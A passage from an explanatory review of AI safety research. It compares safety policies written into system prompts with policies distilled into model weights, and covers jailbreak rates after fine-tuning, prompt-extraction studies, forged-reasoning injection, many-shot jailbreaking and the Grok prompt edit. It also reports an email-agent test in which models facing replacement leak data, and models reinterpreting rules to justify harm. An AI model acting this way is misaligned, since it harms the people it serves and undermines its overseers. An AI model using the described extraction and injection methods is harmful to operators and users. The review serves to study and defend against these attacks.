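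One possible reason is that the successful student learned more than how to begin a refusal. The researchers examined points partway through an answer where the original SmolLM2 would have written a harmful word. On-policy distillation from SafeLM made these words much less likely, while ordinary safety training had little effect on them. However, the researchers plotted five words that they chose because both SafeLM and the successful student strongly suppressed them.

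The benefit shrank in larger models from another family. After math training, a Llama student with three billion parameters had an ASR of 11.57%, compared with 18.74% for ordinary safety training. For a student with eight billion parameters, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. The benefit was larger in a model that also accepts images. Fine-tuning on science questions raised that model's ASR from zero to 8.82%, while the version with ordinary safety training reached 33.26%.

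The protection also failed when the researchers deliberately replaced some of the math examples with harmful answers. At 10% replacement, the distilled SmolLM2 had an ASR of 51.0% on a separate set of unsafe questions, compared with 57.4% for ordinary safety training. At 20% and above, there was no real difference between them. SafeLM, the teacher model, did much better, with an ASR of 23.2% at 20%, so distillation had transferred only part of its durability.

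This is the best evidence so far that how developers install safety can affect how long it lasts, but it comes from a single, weak safety-pretrained teacher. SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, barely above guessing. The on-policy and ordinary versions also measured KL in opposite directions, so the source of the answers may not explain the whole gap between them. The comparison included no RL-trained model, and SafeLM had learned general caution from rewritten web pages, not a written policy with distinctions like the one in the car-theft rule.

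### Teaching the specification before the behavior

Pretraining a model from scratch for every policy would take a great deal of compute. Midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, takes less. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship program, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) generated varied documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, including its rules and the reasons for them. They trained models on these documents first, then on example conversations that show the model acting on the rules.

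In a small demonstration, two copies of a Llama model were trained on different documents and then on identical conversations expressing the same preferences among cheeses. One copy's documents explained the preferences by affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. After training, the first copy also preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics, so the documents had changed what the models learned from the same conversations.

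For a more serious test, they made the model a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data. The example conversations contained nothing like this. The table gives the average rate of harmful behavior:

| Training | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Qwen3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on example reasoning and answers | 48% | 14% |
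| Midtraining, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment. OpenAI's full method adds RL, so the result doesn't show that midtraining beats deliberative alignment as OpenAI uses it. Midtraining's advantage also depended on the amount of data, since SFT alone also brought Qwen3's rate close to zero when given enough examples of reasoning.

After training on a specification of bare rules, Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action, much as Khursheed and colleagues' model did when it excused a homemade blade. Adding explanations of the rules cut the rate of such reinterpretations from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. A developer who plans to distill a policy therefore has a reason to include the purpose of the car-theft rule along with the rule.

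Li and colleagues tested how well the training carried over to new situations, but not whether it survived a customer's fine-tuning. The shipping-charter experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that it might not survive. Their model had also learned its rules from documents, and a small share of conflicting examples made it break them in most cases.

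## What an attacker gains from policy text in the context

Supporters of distilled policies have a simple security argument:

1. Some attacks work on the policy text in the model's context.
2. Distillation takes that text out of the context.
3. Therefore, distillation removes those attacks.

The argument also requires that an attacker who loses the policy text has no equivalent attack on the trained behavior, a premise supporters tend to leave out. If such an attack exists, a user who can no longer argue with the written car-theft rule may still get instructions for stealing a car another way.

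A written policy gives attackers four main openings. Users can give instructions that conflict with it, or claim that one of its exceptions covers them. In a long conversation, the policy becomes a small and distant part of the context and may lose influence. And whoever controls the prompt can omit or alter the policy. (Users who get the model to disclose the text can also tailor their attacks to its wording.)

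### How a model should settle a conflict

The main defense against conflicting instructions is the instruction hierarchy, the trained habit of ranking system text above user text. OpenAI's current order has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo and colleagues define it with sets. Let B₀ be all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the system message. Then

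Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message contains the car-theft rule, the developer asks for answers in Spanish, and the user demands full instructions for starting a keyless car. The system message allows only a broad overview, and the developer's message further limits the model to overviews in Spanish. None of these meets the user's demand, so the model ignores it and gives an overview in Spanish.

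If the developer has distilled the rule into the weights and removed it from the system message, the set contains every answer in Spanish, including full instructions, and the user's demand doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction. The instruction hierarchy then gives no reason to refuse, so any refusal has to come from the trained policy. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that jailbreaks attack trained safety behavior and often don't conflict with any earlier instruction.

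Models learn the ranking of instruction levels from examples. Wallace and colleagues split up requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. They also trained it to ignore lower-level instructions that conflicted with higher-level ones. Describing the ranking in the system prompt without this training worked far worse, although combining the two sometimes worked best. Since the ranking is itself a kind of policy, this is weak evidence in favor of training policies into the weights.

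Guo and colleagues used simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. They included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything. Without those requests, the model's average score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

The training also made the model better at using a written safety policy. The large drop in unsafe behavior after training was measured with a safety specification in the system prompt. Given the same specification, GPT-5-Mini without the extra training was less safe in every category of harm. So although attackers can target policy text, it also gives a well-trained model an instruction that outranks the user's.

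### How well written rules hold up

In their 2025 study of system prompt robustness, Mu and colleagues collected prompts from two public stores of custom chatbots. The prompts contained an average of 5.1 rules that a judge could mark as kept or broken. The researchers set aside 14 prompts for testing and built two sets of tests around them:

- **Handwritten tests.** These 239 requests either fit the system prompt or plainly conflict with it, without using any jailbreak tricks. About half add a list of banned words to the prompt.
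- **Distractors.** These 504 tests put 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, into the conversation to draw the model away from its instructions.

GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels 94% of the time. Two existing benchmarks added tests with hostile users. In System-Rules, users try to make a model break the rules of a game or security task. TensorTrust reuses attacks from an online game about guarding an access code. The table gives the share of tests each model passed.

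| Model | Handwritten | Distractors | System-Rules | TensorTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9% | 69.0% | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 61.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with guidance | 57.7% | 78.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with further training | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

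GPT-4o did worse on the distractors than on either set of hostile users, so a system prompt can lose its influence without anyone arguing against it. Distractors generally worked better when spread over several turns than when packed into one message, and adding examples made the multi-turn test harder. o3-mini, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o on the distractors but about the same on TensorTrust. Mu and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model find the relevant rule in a long context more than it helps the model resolve a conflict.

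Models also failed when there was no conflict or distraction. In a test based on an adventure game, the pass rates of all five models tested fell toward zero as the number of if-then rules rose from 1 to 20. An attacker facing a long policy may therefore need only a request that triggers a rule the model overlooks.

The last row of the table shows how much training can help. Mu and colleagues trained the Llama model on realistic system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers. The trained model outscored GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark in the comparison, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to follow the instruction hierarchy.

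The row marked "with guidance" shows a defense that needs policy text in the prompt. Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. For each possible next token t, with C for the system prompt and x for the rest of the conversation, the score is

log p(t | x) + γ × [ log p(t | C, x) − log p(t | x) ]

Setting γ to 1 gives the model's ordinary answer with the prompt. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and it refuses with probability 0.4 without the policy and 0.6 with it. At γ = 2, the weights are 0.6² / 0.4 = 0.90 for refusing and 0.4² / 0.6 = 0.27 for complying, so the probability of refusal rises to 0.77. The gains in the table come from the best setting for each benchmark, and the method did little for the Llama model that had received the further training. An operator can't use this comparison on a distilled policy,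 because the policy is in the weights and changing the context doesn't remove it.

Scores have risen since. On the same two sets of tests, Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini scored 82% on the handwritten set and 88% on the distractor set, rising to 89% and 95% after their training. The extra training also made some older defenses less useful. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the trained model, such additions improved robustness only a little and reduced ability more, and some reduced both.

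People who adjust their attacks still succeed sometimes. OpenAI paid 127 remote workers to make the models break simple rules, with bounties of usually $510 for each combination of model and rule. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained version (52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the model checked the answers, the rate fell to 7.1%. When the researchers used RL to train an attacker model against the trained version, the attacker's success rate kept rising during training.

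These experiments support the premise that some attacks work on the policy text, but most of the rules they tested were unrelated to safety. Breaking a rule about banned words is easier than getting car-theft instructions from a model that was also trained not to give them.

### An altered prompt at xAI

The person who made the unauthorized change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 could edit the prompt directly, so they needed no clever wording. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the edit took place at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's internal policies. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) gives the same account and dates the statement to May 16.

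A distilled policy alone would not have protected Grok against this edit, because the editor added an instruction to the prompt, and a model with a distilled policy still follows its system prompt. The policy would have survived if the editor had instead deleted safety rules from the prompt. To resist the added instruction, the model would need training that ranks the distilled policy above the system message, and the policy would have to cover the subject, since a rule about car theft would not have stopped Grok from bringing up South African politics.

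Several parties can make such a change. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how a model's developer and the organizations that deploy it each add a layer of instructions, and different people can see each layer. A company that builds on someone else's model might therefore notice that its assistant has changed but be unable to read the text that caused the change.

Publishing the prompts helps only if the published copy is current. As promised, xAI put the prompts for its Grok assistant and its bot on X in a public repository. In July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. But Willison found that the line never appeared in the published history. He recommended that xAI update the repository automatically with each new prompt, because its manual process was clearly inadequate.

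### False policies

Distillation removes the developer's policy text from the context, but a user can put other policy text there. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), which describes a defense for AI agents, lists as one sign of an attack a detailed description of a fictional mode whose policies contradict the assistant's real ones. Other users imitate the system message. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5-Mini against fake system messages that gave the attacker authority. Their training made the model more robust to this attack, even though the training had not included it.

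A false policy may be harder to reject when the true one is absent from the context. If the car-theft rule is in the system message, the model can compare the two texts, and only the true one has system rank. If the rule was distilled into the weights, the false policy is the only policy text in the context, and the model has to compare it with what it learned in training. Its recall of that training is imperfect, since o1-preview sometimes invented policies without any encouragement. But a model that has learned to refuse theft instructions under any description may not need to compare anything. Settling this would require testing the same false policies with the rule in the system message and with the rule in the weights.

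Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy may protect it even when the prompt contains no written rule. After Wallace and colleagues' training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more resistant to jailbreaks in a test that put them in the system message. The model therefore can't have resisted by ranking a system message above a user's request. It may have learned more generally to resist text meant to override its behavior, which would also explain why it refused some harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

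### Policy text that returns in the reasoning

Deliberative alignment puts policy text back into the context by design, because the model writes out the rules it recalls, and each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next. When the model answers the question about keyless cars, its context may contain a paraphrase of the car-theft rule, even though the developer never sent that rule.

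The recalled rule also comes after the user's message, so the message can influence it. If r is the probability that the model recalls the right rule, a is the probability of a safe answer when it does, and b is the probability when it doesn't, then

P(safe) = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model answers safely 97% of the time when it recalls the right rule and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it recalls the rule 98% of the time, about 4% of its answers are unsafe. If an attacker disguises the request so that recall drops to 70%, about 20% are unsafe, even though the model still applies the rule equally well when it recalls it. A rule in the system prompt is always present in the same wording, although the model can still overlook it.

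Attackers can also plant forged reasoning in the context. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its role label. Attacks with forged reasoning succeeded 60% of the time against frontier models that otherwise almost never failed.

Recalled policy text may matter less than it seems to, however. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that, in open reasoning models of moderate size, the start of the reasoning largely predicted whether the model would refuse. Later passages that looked like careful deliberation about safety had little influence on the outcome. If larger models work the same way, an attacker gains little by corrupting the rule halfway through the reasoning, and the developer gains little by having the model recite it. This is consistent with the success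 of forged reasoning, which is already in the input when the model starts to think.

One response is to train a model to judge its own answers as well as the user's request. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* reports that supposedly aligned reasoning models often failed to verify whether their own answers were safe and remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. It attributes this to training that teaches models to detect malicious prompts but not to evaluate their own answers, and proposes training the safety specification into the model through verification. This could help when the model misses a disguised request but its draft plainly contains instructions for theft. The check still relies on the model's memory of the policy, so a gap in that memory could affect both the answer and the check.

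### Attacks that don't need the text

Attackers could still use close equivalents of several attacks if the policy text were not in the context. A user can claim to be a locksmith without having read an exception for locksmiths. The model may even supply the excuse itself, as the models trained on a constitution usually did in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment.

Long conversations can also weaken trained behavior. Mu and colleagues compare their distractor results with many-shot jailbreaking, an attack Anil and colleagues described in 2024. It fills the context with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests, and it works on models whose safety behavior is trained into the weights.

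These substitutes limit how much removing the policy text can help. Suppose an attacker tries 100 harmful requests. Attacks on the policy text succeed on 20 of them and other attacks succeed on 30, including 15 on which both kinds work, so the attacker gets 35 harmful answers. If distillation removes every attack on the text and changes nothing else, the attacker still gets 30, losing only the five that required an attack on the text. Distillation could cancel even that reduction if it made the other attacks slightly more effective.

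| Attack | If the policy is only in the weights |
|---|---|
| Omitting or deleting the rule | Removed, for anyone who controls only the prompt |
| Arguing from the rule's exact wording | Mostly removed, unless the model recites the rule or the developer publishes it |
| Telling the model to ignore its rules | Remains, with no higher-ranked text against it |
| Claiming an exception | Remains |
| Filling a long conversation with bad examples | Remains |
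| Adding a contrary instruction to the system prompt | Remains |
| Presenting a false policy | Remains, and may be harder for the model to recognize |
| Disguising a request so that the model recalls the wrong rule | Becomes possible in models that recall their policy |

The clearest benefit of distillation is therefore that it protects against someone omitting the policy from the prompt or deleting it. This helps where many operators write their own prompts, but does little against a chat user, who cannot delete the rule anyway.

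Distillation also makes some failures harder to diagnose. If an assistant with a prompt-supplied policy explains how to steal a car, the operator can check the log for the rule, reword it, and retry the request. xAI could date its problem to within minutes because the cause was an edit to the prompt. With a distilled policy, the same answer could occur because training never covered the request, later fine-tuning damaged the rule, or the user's message led the model to recall a different rule. A chain of thought may offer a clue, but it is weak evidence if the answer was already fixed before the model wrote out its reasoning.

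## Whether a safety policy in the prompt can and should be secret

An attacker who has read the car-theft rule knows that the model may give a broad overview, and can ask questions near the line between an overview and instructions. Many operators therefore treat their system prompts as confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. Prompt extraction (getting a model to disclose its system prompt through conversation) still works on most deployed assistants. It is less clear whether disclosing a safety policy does much harm.

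### What consistent answers prove

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models. The agent had 20 attempts per model and favored the approaches that had worked best so far. A single question was enough to extract the prompt from 33 of the models.

Most developers keep their prompts private, so the researchers usually had no original to compare with the agent's results. They measured instead whether a model described its instructions the same way each time. If a₁ and a₂ are answers to the same approach and b is an answer to a different one, the consistency score is

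½ × [ sim(a₁, a₂) + sim(a₁, b) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two texts, which is higher when their meanings are closer. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.846 on the first comparison and 0.809 on the second, an average of about 0.83. Zheng and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction, and all 41 models reached it. Only 30 reached 0.8, and 19 reached 0.85.

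For a few products, the researchers could compare the extracted text with the real prompt:

| Product | Source of the real prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Decompiled software | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool | Open source code | 0.87 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool | Open source code | 0.67 |

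Extraction clearly works on products like these, though less accurately on Codex CLI. But all four have a system prompt to extract, and the other models may not. The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one programming interface. A request sent this way may carry no system prompt, since Anthropic, for example, doesn't add the claude.ai prompt to API requests. When the agent first questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its principles but denied having a document it could quote.

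Consistent answers about a model's rules can be weak evidence of a hidden prompt. A model with no prompt can also describe its rules consistently if training put them in its weights, as good distillation should. Suppose half of the models have a hidden prompt, and 95% of those and 90% of the rest give consistent answers. A consistent answer then raises the probability of a hidden prompt from 50% to about 51%.

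The extracted text was also mostly vague. About 68% of the extractions contained only a basic identity and general guidelines, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and 2% were verbatim. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one, yet all eleven passed the consistency test.

In separate tests with known prompts, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Every model in those tests had a prompt, so the correlation can't show whether the score distinguishes models with a hidden prompt from models without one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that without the original prompt, the score measures agreement and not accuracy. Their 100% success rate therefore means that every model described its rules consistently, but it is unknown how many of those descriptions are real prompts.

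The researchers also tested two defenses on four leading models with known prompts. Without a defense, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.719 to the original prompt. A line asking the model not to share its configuration lowered the average by 6.0%, to 0.676, though it slightly raised the similarity for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction that described the known kinds of attack lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

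Those percentages probably understate how well both defenses work. The researchers built the test prompts from what the models had said about themselves in the first experiment, so a model that disclosed nothing and only described its usual principles would still score well above zero. If such a model scored 0.5, the longer instruction would have removed 60% of the similarity above that baseline, and the short one about 20%.

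### Planted codes and real applications

Planting a known secret in the prompt lets researchers verify a leak. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a human researcher then tried to obtain the code, and only an exact copy counted as a leak.

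The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 could not take part, for example because they produced only audio, and the remaining 50 did not reveal it. Those 50 included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code. The researchers ran more than 2,700 further conversations and got the code in only one. This fits the evidence that developers have become much better at training models to obey system prompts. But newer models were not always safer, since GPT-5.4 revealed the code and the earlier GPT-5 did not.

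According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a capture shows that a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. They caution that it doesn't show the model would disclose a real password or answer a harmful request, and that a failure to capture doesn't prove the model is secure.

A safety policy is also harder to protect than a code, because an attacker needs every character of a code but can learn nearly as much from a paraphrase of the car-theft rule as from the original. Some of the 50 models might summarize their rules for anyone who asks, even if they never repeat a code.

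An attacker only needs to extract the prompt once, because they can then save the text and share it. Public collections on GitHub already contain the prompts of more than 30 AI products.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, tested 14,904 deployed custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. About 92% disclosed their system prompts (the paper gives both 92.20% and 92.90%), and the most popular ones were not reliably safer. Most of these applications date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the figure describes an older generation of products.

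In a newer survey that covers more companies, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Between 81.0% and 93.5% of the applications on each platform leaked their prompts, 1,064 out of 1,200 in total. Where possible, the researchers asked the developer to confirm that the leaked text was real. Otherwise they relied on consistent answers, which is less of a problem here because the applications run on prompts written by their developers.

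About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 553, had an instruction not to disclose the prompt. That figure leaves out the applications that did not leak, so it can't show by itself how well such instructions work, but it does allow a lower limit on the leak rate. Even if all 136 applications that did not leak also had the instruction, the leak rate among applications with the instruction would be 553 / 689, or 80%.

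### Why one study found that a simple instruction works

Das, Amini and Wu (2025) reported a much more encouraging result in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Without a defense, their attacks extracted between 29% and 99% of the prompts from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, depending on the attack and the dataset. After they added a safety instruction to the prompt, the attacks extracted none from either model.

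The instruction failed on weaker models. Gemma 2, with nine billion weights, still disclosed 65% to 75% of its prompts, and Falcon 3 disclosed 79% on one dataset. With the instruction in place, the reported success rates of all three attacks are identical for each combination of model and dataset, which separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce.

Even if the zeros are right, they come from three fixed attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that learned from each response. It made ten attempts per round against Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prompt contained three invented credentials. Rules against revealing them had still prevented full disclosure after 25 rounds but failed at round 49, after nearly 500 attempts. Repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt delayed full disclosure until round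 277. In each case the model leaked only fragments for a long time and then nearly everything in a single answer, so a short test would have made the defense look far better than it was.

The studies also count different things as leaks:

| Study | Attacker | What counts as a leak | Result with an instruction not to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Three fixed attacks | Text at least 0.9 similar to the prompt | 0% on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, up to 79% on smaller models |
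| Zheng and colleagues | Agent that adapts | No cutoff; average similarity | Similarity falls from 0.719 to 0.676 |
| Deep and colleagues | Agent that adapts over hundreds of rounds | Exact credentials or phrases | Near-total disclosure at round 49 |
| Yang and colleagues | Known attacks, ten tries each | Text confirmed by the developer or by two researchers | At least 80% of applications leak |

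Zheng and colleagues obtained an average similarity of 0.719 with no defense, but an extraction with that score would be a failure by the standard of Das and colleagues. Such differences in measurement explain much of the apparent conflict. A short instruction can stop a capable model from reciting its prompt word for word to someone who tries a few standard attacks. It is much weaker against a persistent attacker who would accept a summary, which is all that someone studying a safety policy needs.

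Yang and colleagues suggest why such instructions fail, based on a study of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. During the first part of the answer in successful attacks, the model's attention moved away from the protective instruction and toward the attacker's request. To counter this, they placed a learned soft prompt after the instruction. It resisted leaks about as well as the strongest existing defenses, and the application's usefulness was on average more than 33% higher than under those defenses.

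### Checks outside the model

An operator can also have ordinary software inspect each answer before the user receives it. Deep and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. In 15,000 attacks, half of them with other defenses also in place, nothing leaked. They conclude that operators should never rely on a model to guard its own secrets. (Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such protections.)

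This is convincing for passwords but not for policies. The filter searched for pieces of the prompt, and so did the test for leaks, which looked for the exact credentials, the assistant's name and word-for-word phrases of at least seven words. A paraphrased policy could therefore pass the filter without counting as a leak. Das and colleagues measured similarity of meaning and found that their own filter let through as many as 32% of prompts on one dataset with Llama 3.

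A filter that caught every paraphrase of the policy would also block ordinary refusals. When a model replies that it can outline how car thieves work but can't explain how to start a particular car, it is paraphrasing its rule on car theft. An assistant therefore can't explain its refusals properly and keep the rules behind them secret.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in front of the model instead. Its detector looks for single suspicious requests and for series of related requests that look innocent separately. Against two attackers that adapted to its decisions, it held word-for-word leaks of whole prompts to between 0% and 1%, and leaks that contained the prompt among other text to between 1% and 9%. It wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless requests. At the highest rate, a service with a million harmless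 requests a day would block 34,000 of them. The detector also can't connect attempts that an attacker spreads over several accounts.

### The case for hiding the policy

Supporters of secrecy argue that attackers who can read a policy can see its exceptions. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in detail once the user has established an educational context. Anyone who reads that exception can claim that context. If the policy is hidden, attackers have to find the exception by trial and error, which takes time and gives the operator a chance to notice them.

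Only 0.8% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' survey disclosed internal rules for resisting attacks, and 1.6% disclosed access secrets such as API keys. One travel-planning application had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could run up charges on the developer's account.

An operator who spent months writing a prompt also has a good commercial reason to keep it secret. Every leaked prompt in the survey contained enough of the application's logic for a competitor to copy the application. But this reason applies to the whole prompt, not specifically to the safety rules. An operator could publish those rules and keep the rest private.

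Leaked prompts have contributed to more serious attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in the coding assistant Windsurf, where an attacker who knew the prompt could exploit a poorly protected tool to obtain private configuration files. But the tool's excessive access caused the damage, and proper access controls would have prevented it even if the attacker knew the full prompt.

Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports without assigning a severity.

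### The case for publishing it

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, warns that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or serve as a security control. The extraction results support this advice, so an operator whose safety depends on a hidden exception has to assume that somebody will eventually read it.

Cryptographers follow a similar principle and design systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. The comparison is imperfect because a safety policy has no key. Its exceptions have to work for honest strangers, and a dishonest stranger can claim the same circumstances. Publishing the policy could therefore help an attacker in a way that publishing an encryption method does not. The comparison still suggests that an exception is badly designed if it is safe only while nobody knows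 about it.

Publishing the policy also helps honest users. A locksmith who gets a refusal can read the car-theft rule, see that overviews are allowed, and ask a question the model can answer. Auditors can compare the assistant's behavior with its stated rules and report where they differ.

Anthropic's publishing practice shows that it considers much of this text safe to disclose. Its published prompt for Claude Opus 5 contains rules on refusals and child safety, as well as a statement that the separate safeguards on Claude Fable are deliberately conservative, sometimes catch harmless requests, and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI has also made parts of its policy public, including the car-theft rule.

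Publication is often incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of each current model's main prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison regrets that it doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork. Outsiders fill some of the gaps with leaks. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) traced changes between versions using a copy from a public collection of leaked prompts.

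Extraction can also support an audit. If a company publishes its prompt, an outsider can extract the one in use and compare the two, as Zheng and colleagues did with Grok. Such checks are useful because published prompts can be incomplete, as xAI's turned out to be in July 2025.

### Whether knowing the policy makes jailbreaks easier

The argument for secrecy depends on the claim that an attacker with the policy gets more harmful answers than an equally capable attacker without it. Zheng and colleagues call extraction the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack, and Yang and colleagues say that leaked rules enable targeted attacks. But none of these extraction studies compares jailbreaks with and without the leaked text, and no other published experiment appears to have done so.

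A simple experiment could measure how much disclosing the policy helps attackers. Researchers could put the policy in a model's prompt and give two groups of attackers the same harmful requests and the same number of attempts. One group would receive the policy and the other an unrelated text of equal length. If the first group succeeded on 14% of requests and the second on 12%, disclosure would have raised the success rate by two percentage points. The operator could weigh that increase against the drawbacks of secrecy, such as requests that a detector wrongly blocks and refusals that nobody can explain.

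How much an attacker gains from seeing a policy probably depends on the policy. An attacker learns nothing new from reading that a model refuses to help with theft, but could learn a good deal from reading that it makes an exception for verified locksmiths and what it accepts as verification. A sensible operator might therefore publish the rules but not the details of how its software detects abuse, and would keep passwords out of the prompt.

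### If the policy is in the weights

Distilling the policy removes its text from the context, so an attacker has no prompt to copy. Ordinary context distillation also trains the model only on answers, so the model may never learn the policy's wording.

A model trained on the policy document itself, however, may memorize it. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. According to Willison (2025), Weiss generated the text ten times, and the only difference was a missing parenthetical remark. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, as Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* reports. The consistent outputs had correctly indicated a real text, but the model was reproducing it from its weights rather than from the prompt.

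Anthropic released the full document in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. It was over 35,000 tokens long, more than ten times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.5 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Deliberative alignment might allow similar leaks, since it trains a model to recall its safety specification. But the model may recall the specification incorrectly, and an attacker would have no original to check against.

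An attacker can also learn a distilled rule without seeing its text, by observing which requests the model answers. Suppose questions about car theft fall into 16 levels of detail and the model answers everything below some fixed level. An attacker who halves the number of possible limits with each question can find the right one in four questions. A real model is less predictable and would take more, but asking a few dozen questions takes little effort. The same method works on a hidden rule in a prompt, so secrecy protects a simple threshold only until an attacker probes it. A rare exception is much harder to discover this way, because the attacker has to guess that it exists.

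Distillation also makes auditing harder. Auditors can compare a published prompt with an extracted one, but they can't read a policy out of the weights to check it against the published version. They have to test the model on requests that each rule allows and requests that it forbids, and they too will miss any exception that nobody thought to test.

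## Direct comparisons under jailbreak attack

A few studies have compared a safety policy in a model's prompt with the same policy trained into that model's weights. Their results differ on which works better, partly because the studies distilled the policy differently and measured over-refusal on requests of different difficulty.

### One guideline, used both ways

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, had reasoning models write their own safety guideline. Their method, SGASA, which they revised in 2026, has four steps:

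1. Show the model a small set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and have it write a guideline for telling them apart.
2. Apply the guideline to new requests, and show the model up to eight harmful ones it answered and eight harmless ones it refused.
3. Have the model rewrite the guideline, repeat this for four rounds, and keep the version that scores best on a separate set of requests.
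4. Either put the guideline in the prompt, or distill it by SFT, using only the prompted answers that were correct.

The main test was WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks modeled on tactics from real chats, along with harmless requests that resemble them. GPT-4o judged every answer that wasn't an explicit refusal.

| Model | Guideline | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless look-alikes answered |
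|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| | In the prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| | Distilled by SFT | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 52.4% | 96.2% |
| | In the prompt | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| | Distilled by SFT | 94.3% | 80.9% |

For the 8B model, the prompt was better on both measures, so it wins however a developer weighs them. For the 14B model, distillation was 1.9 points safer but refused 15.3 points more of the harmless requests. If over-refusal gets a weight w and safety gets 1 − w, distillation wins only when

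0.019 × (1 − w) > 0.153 × w

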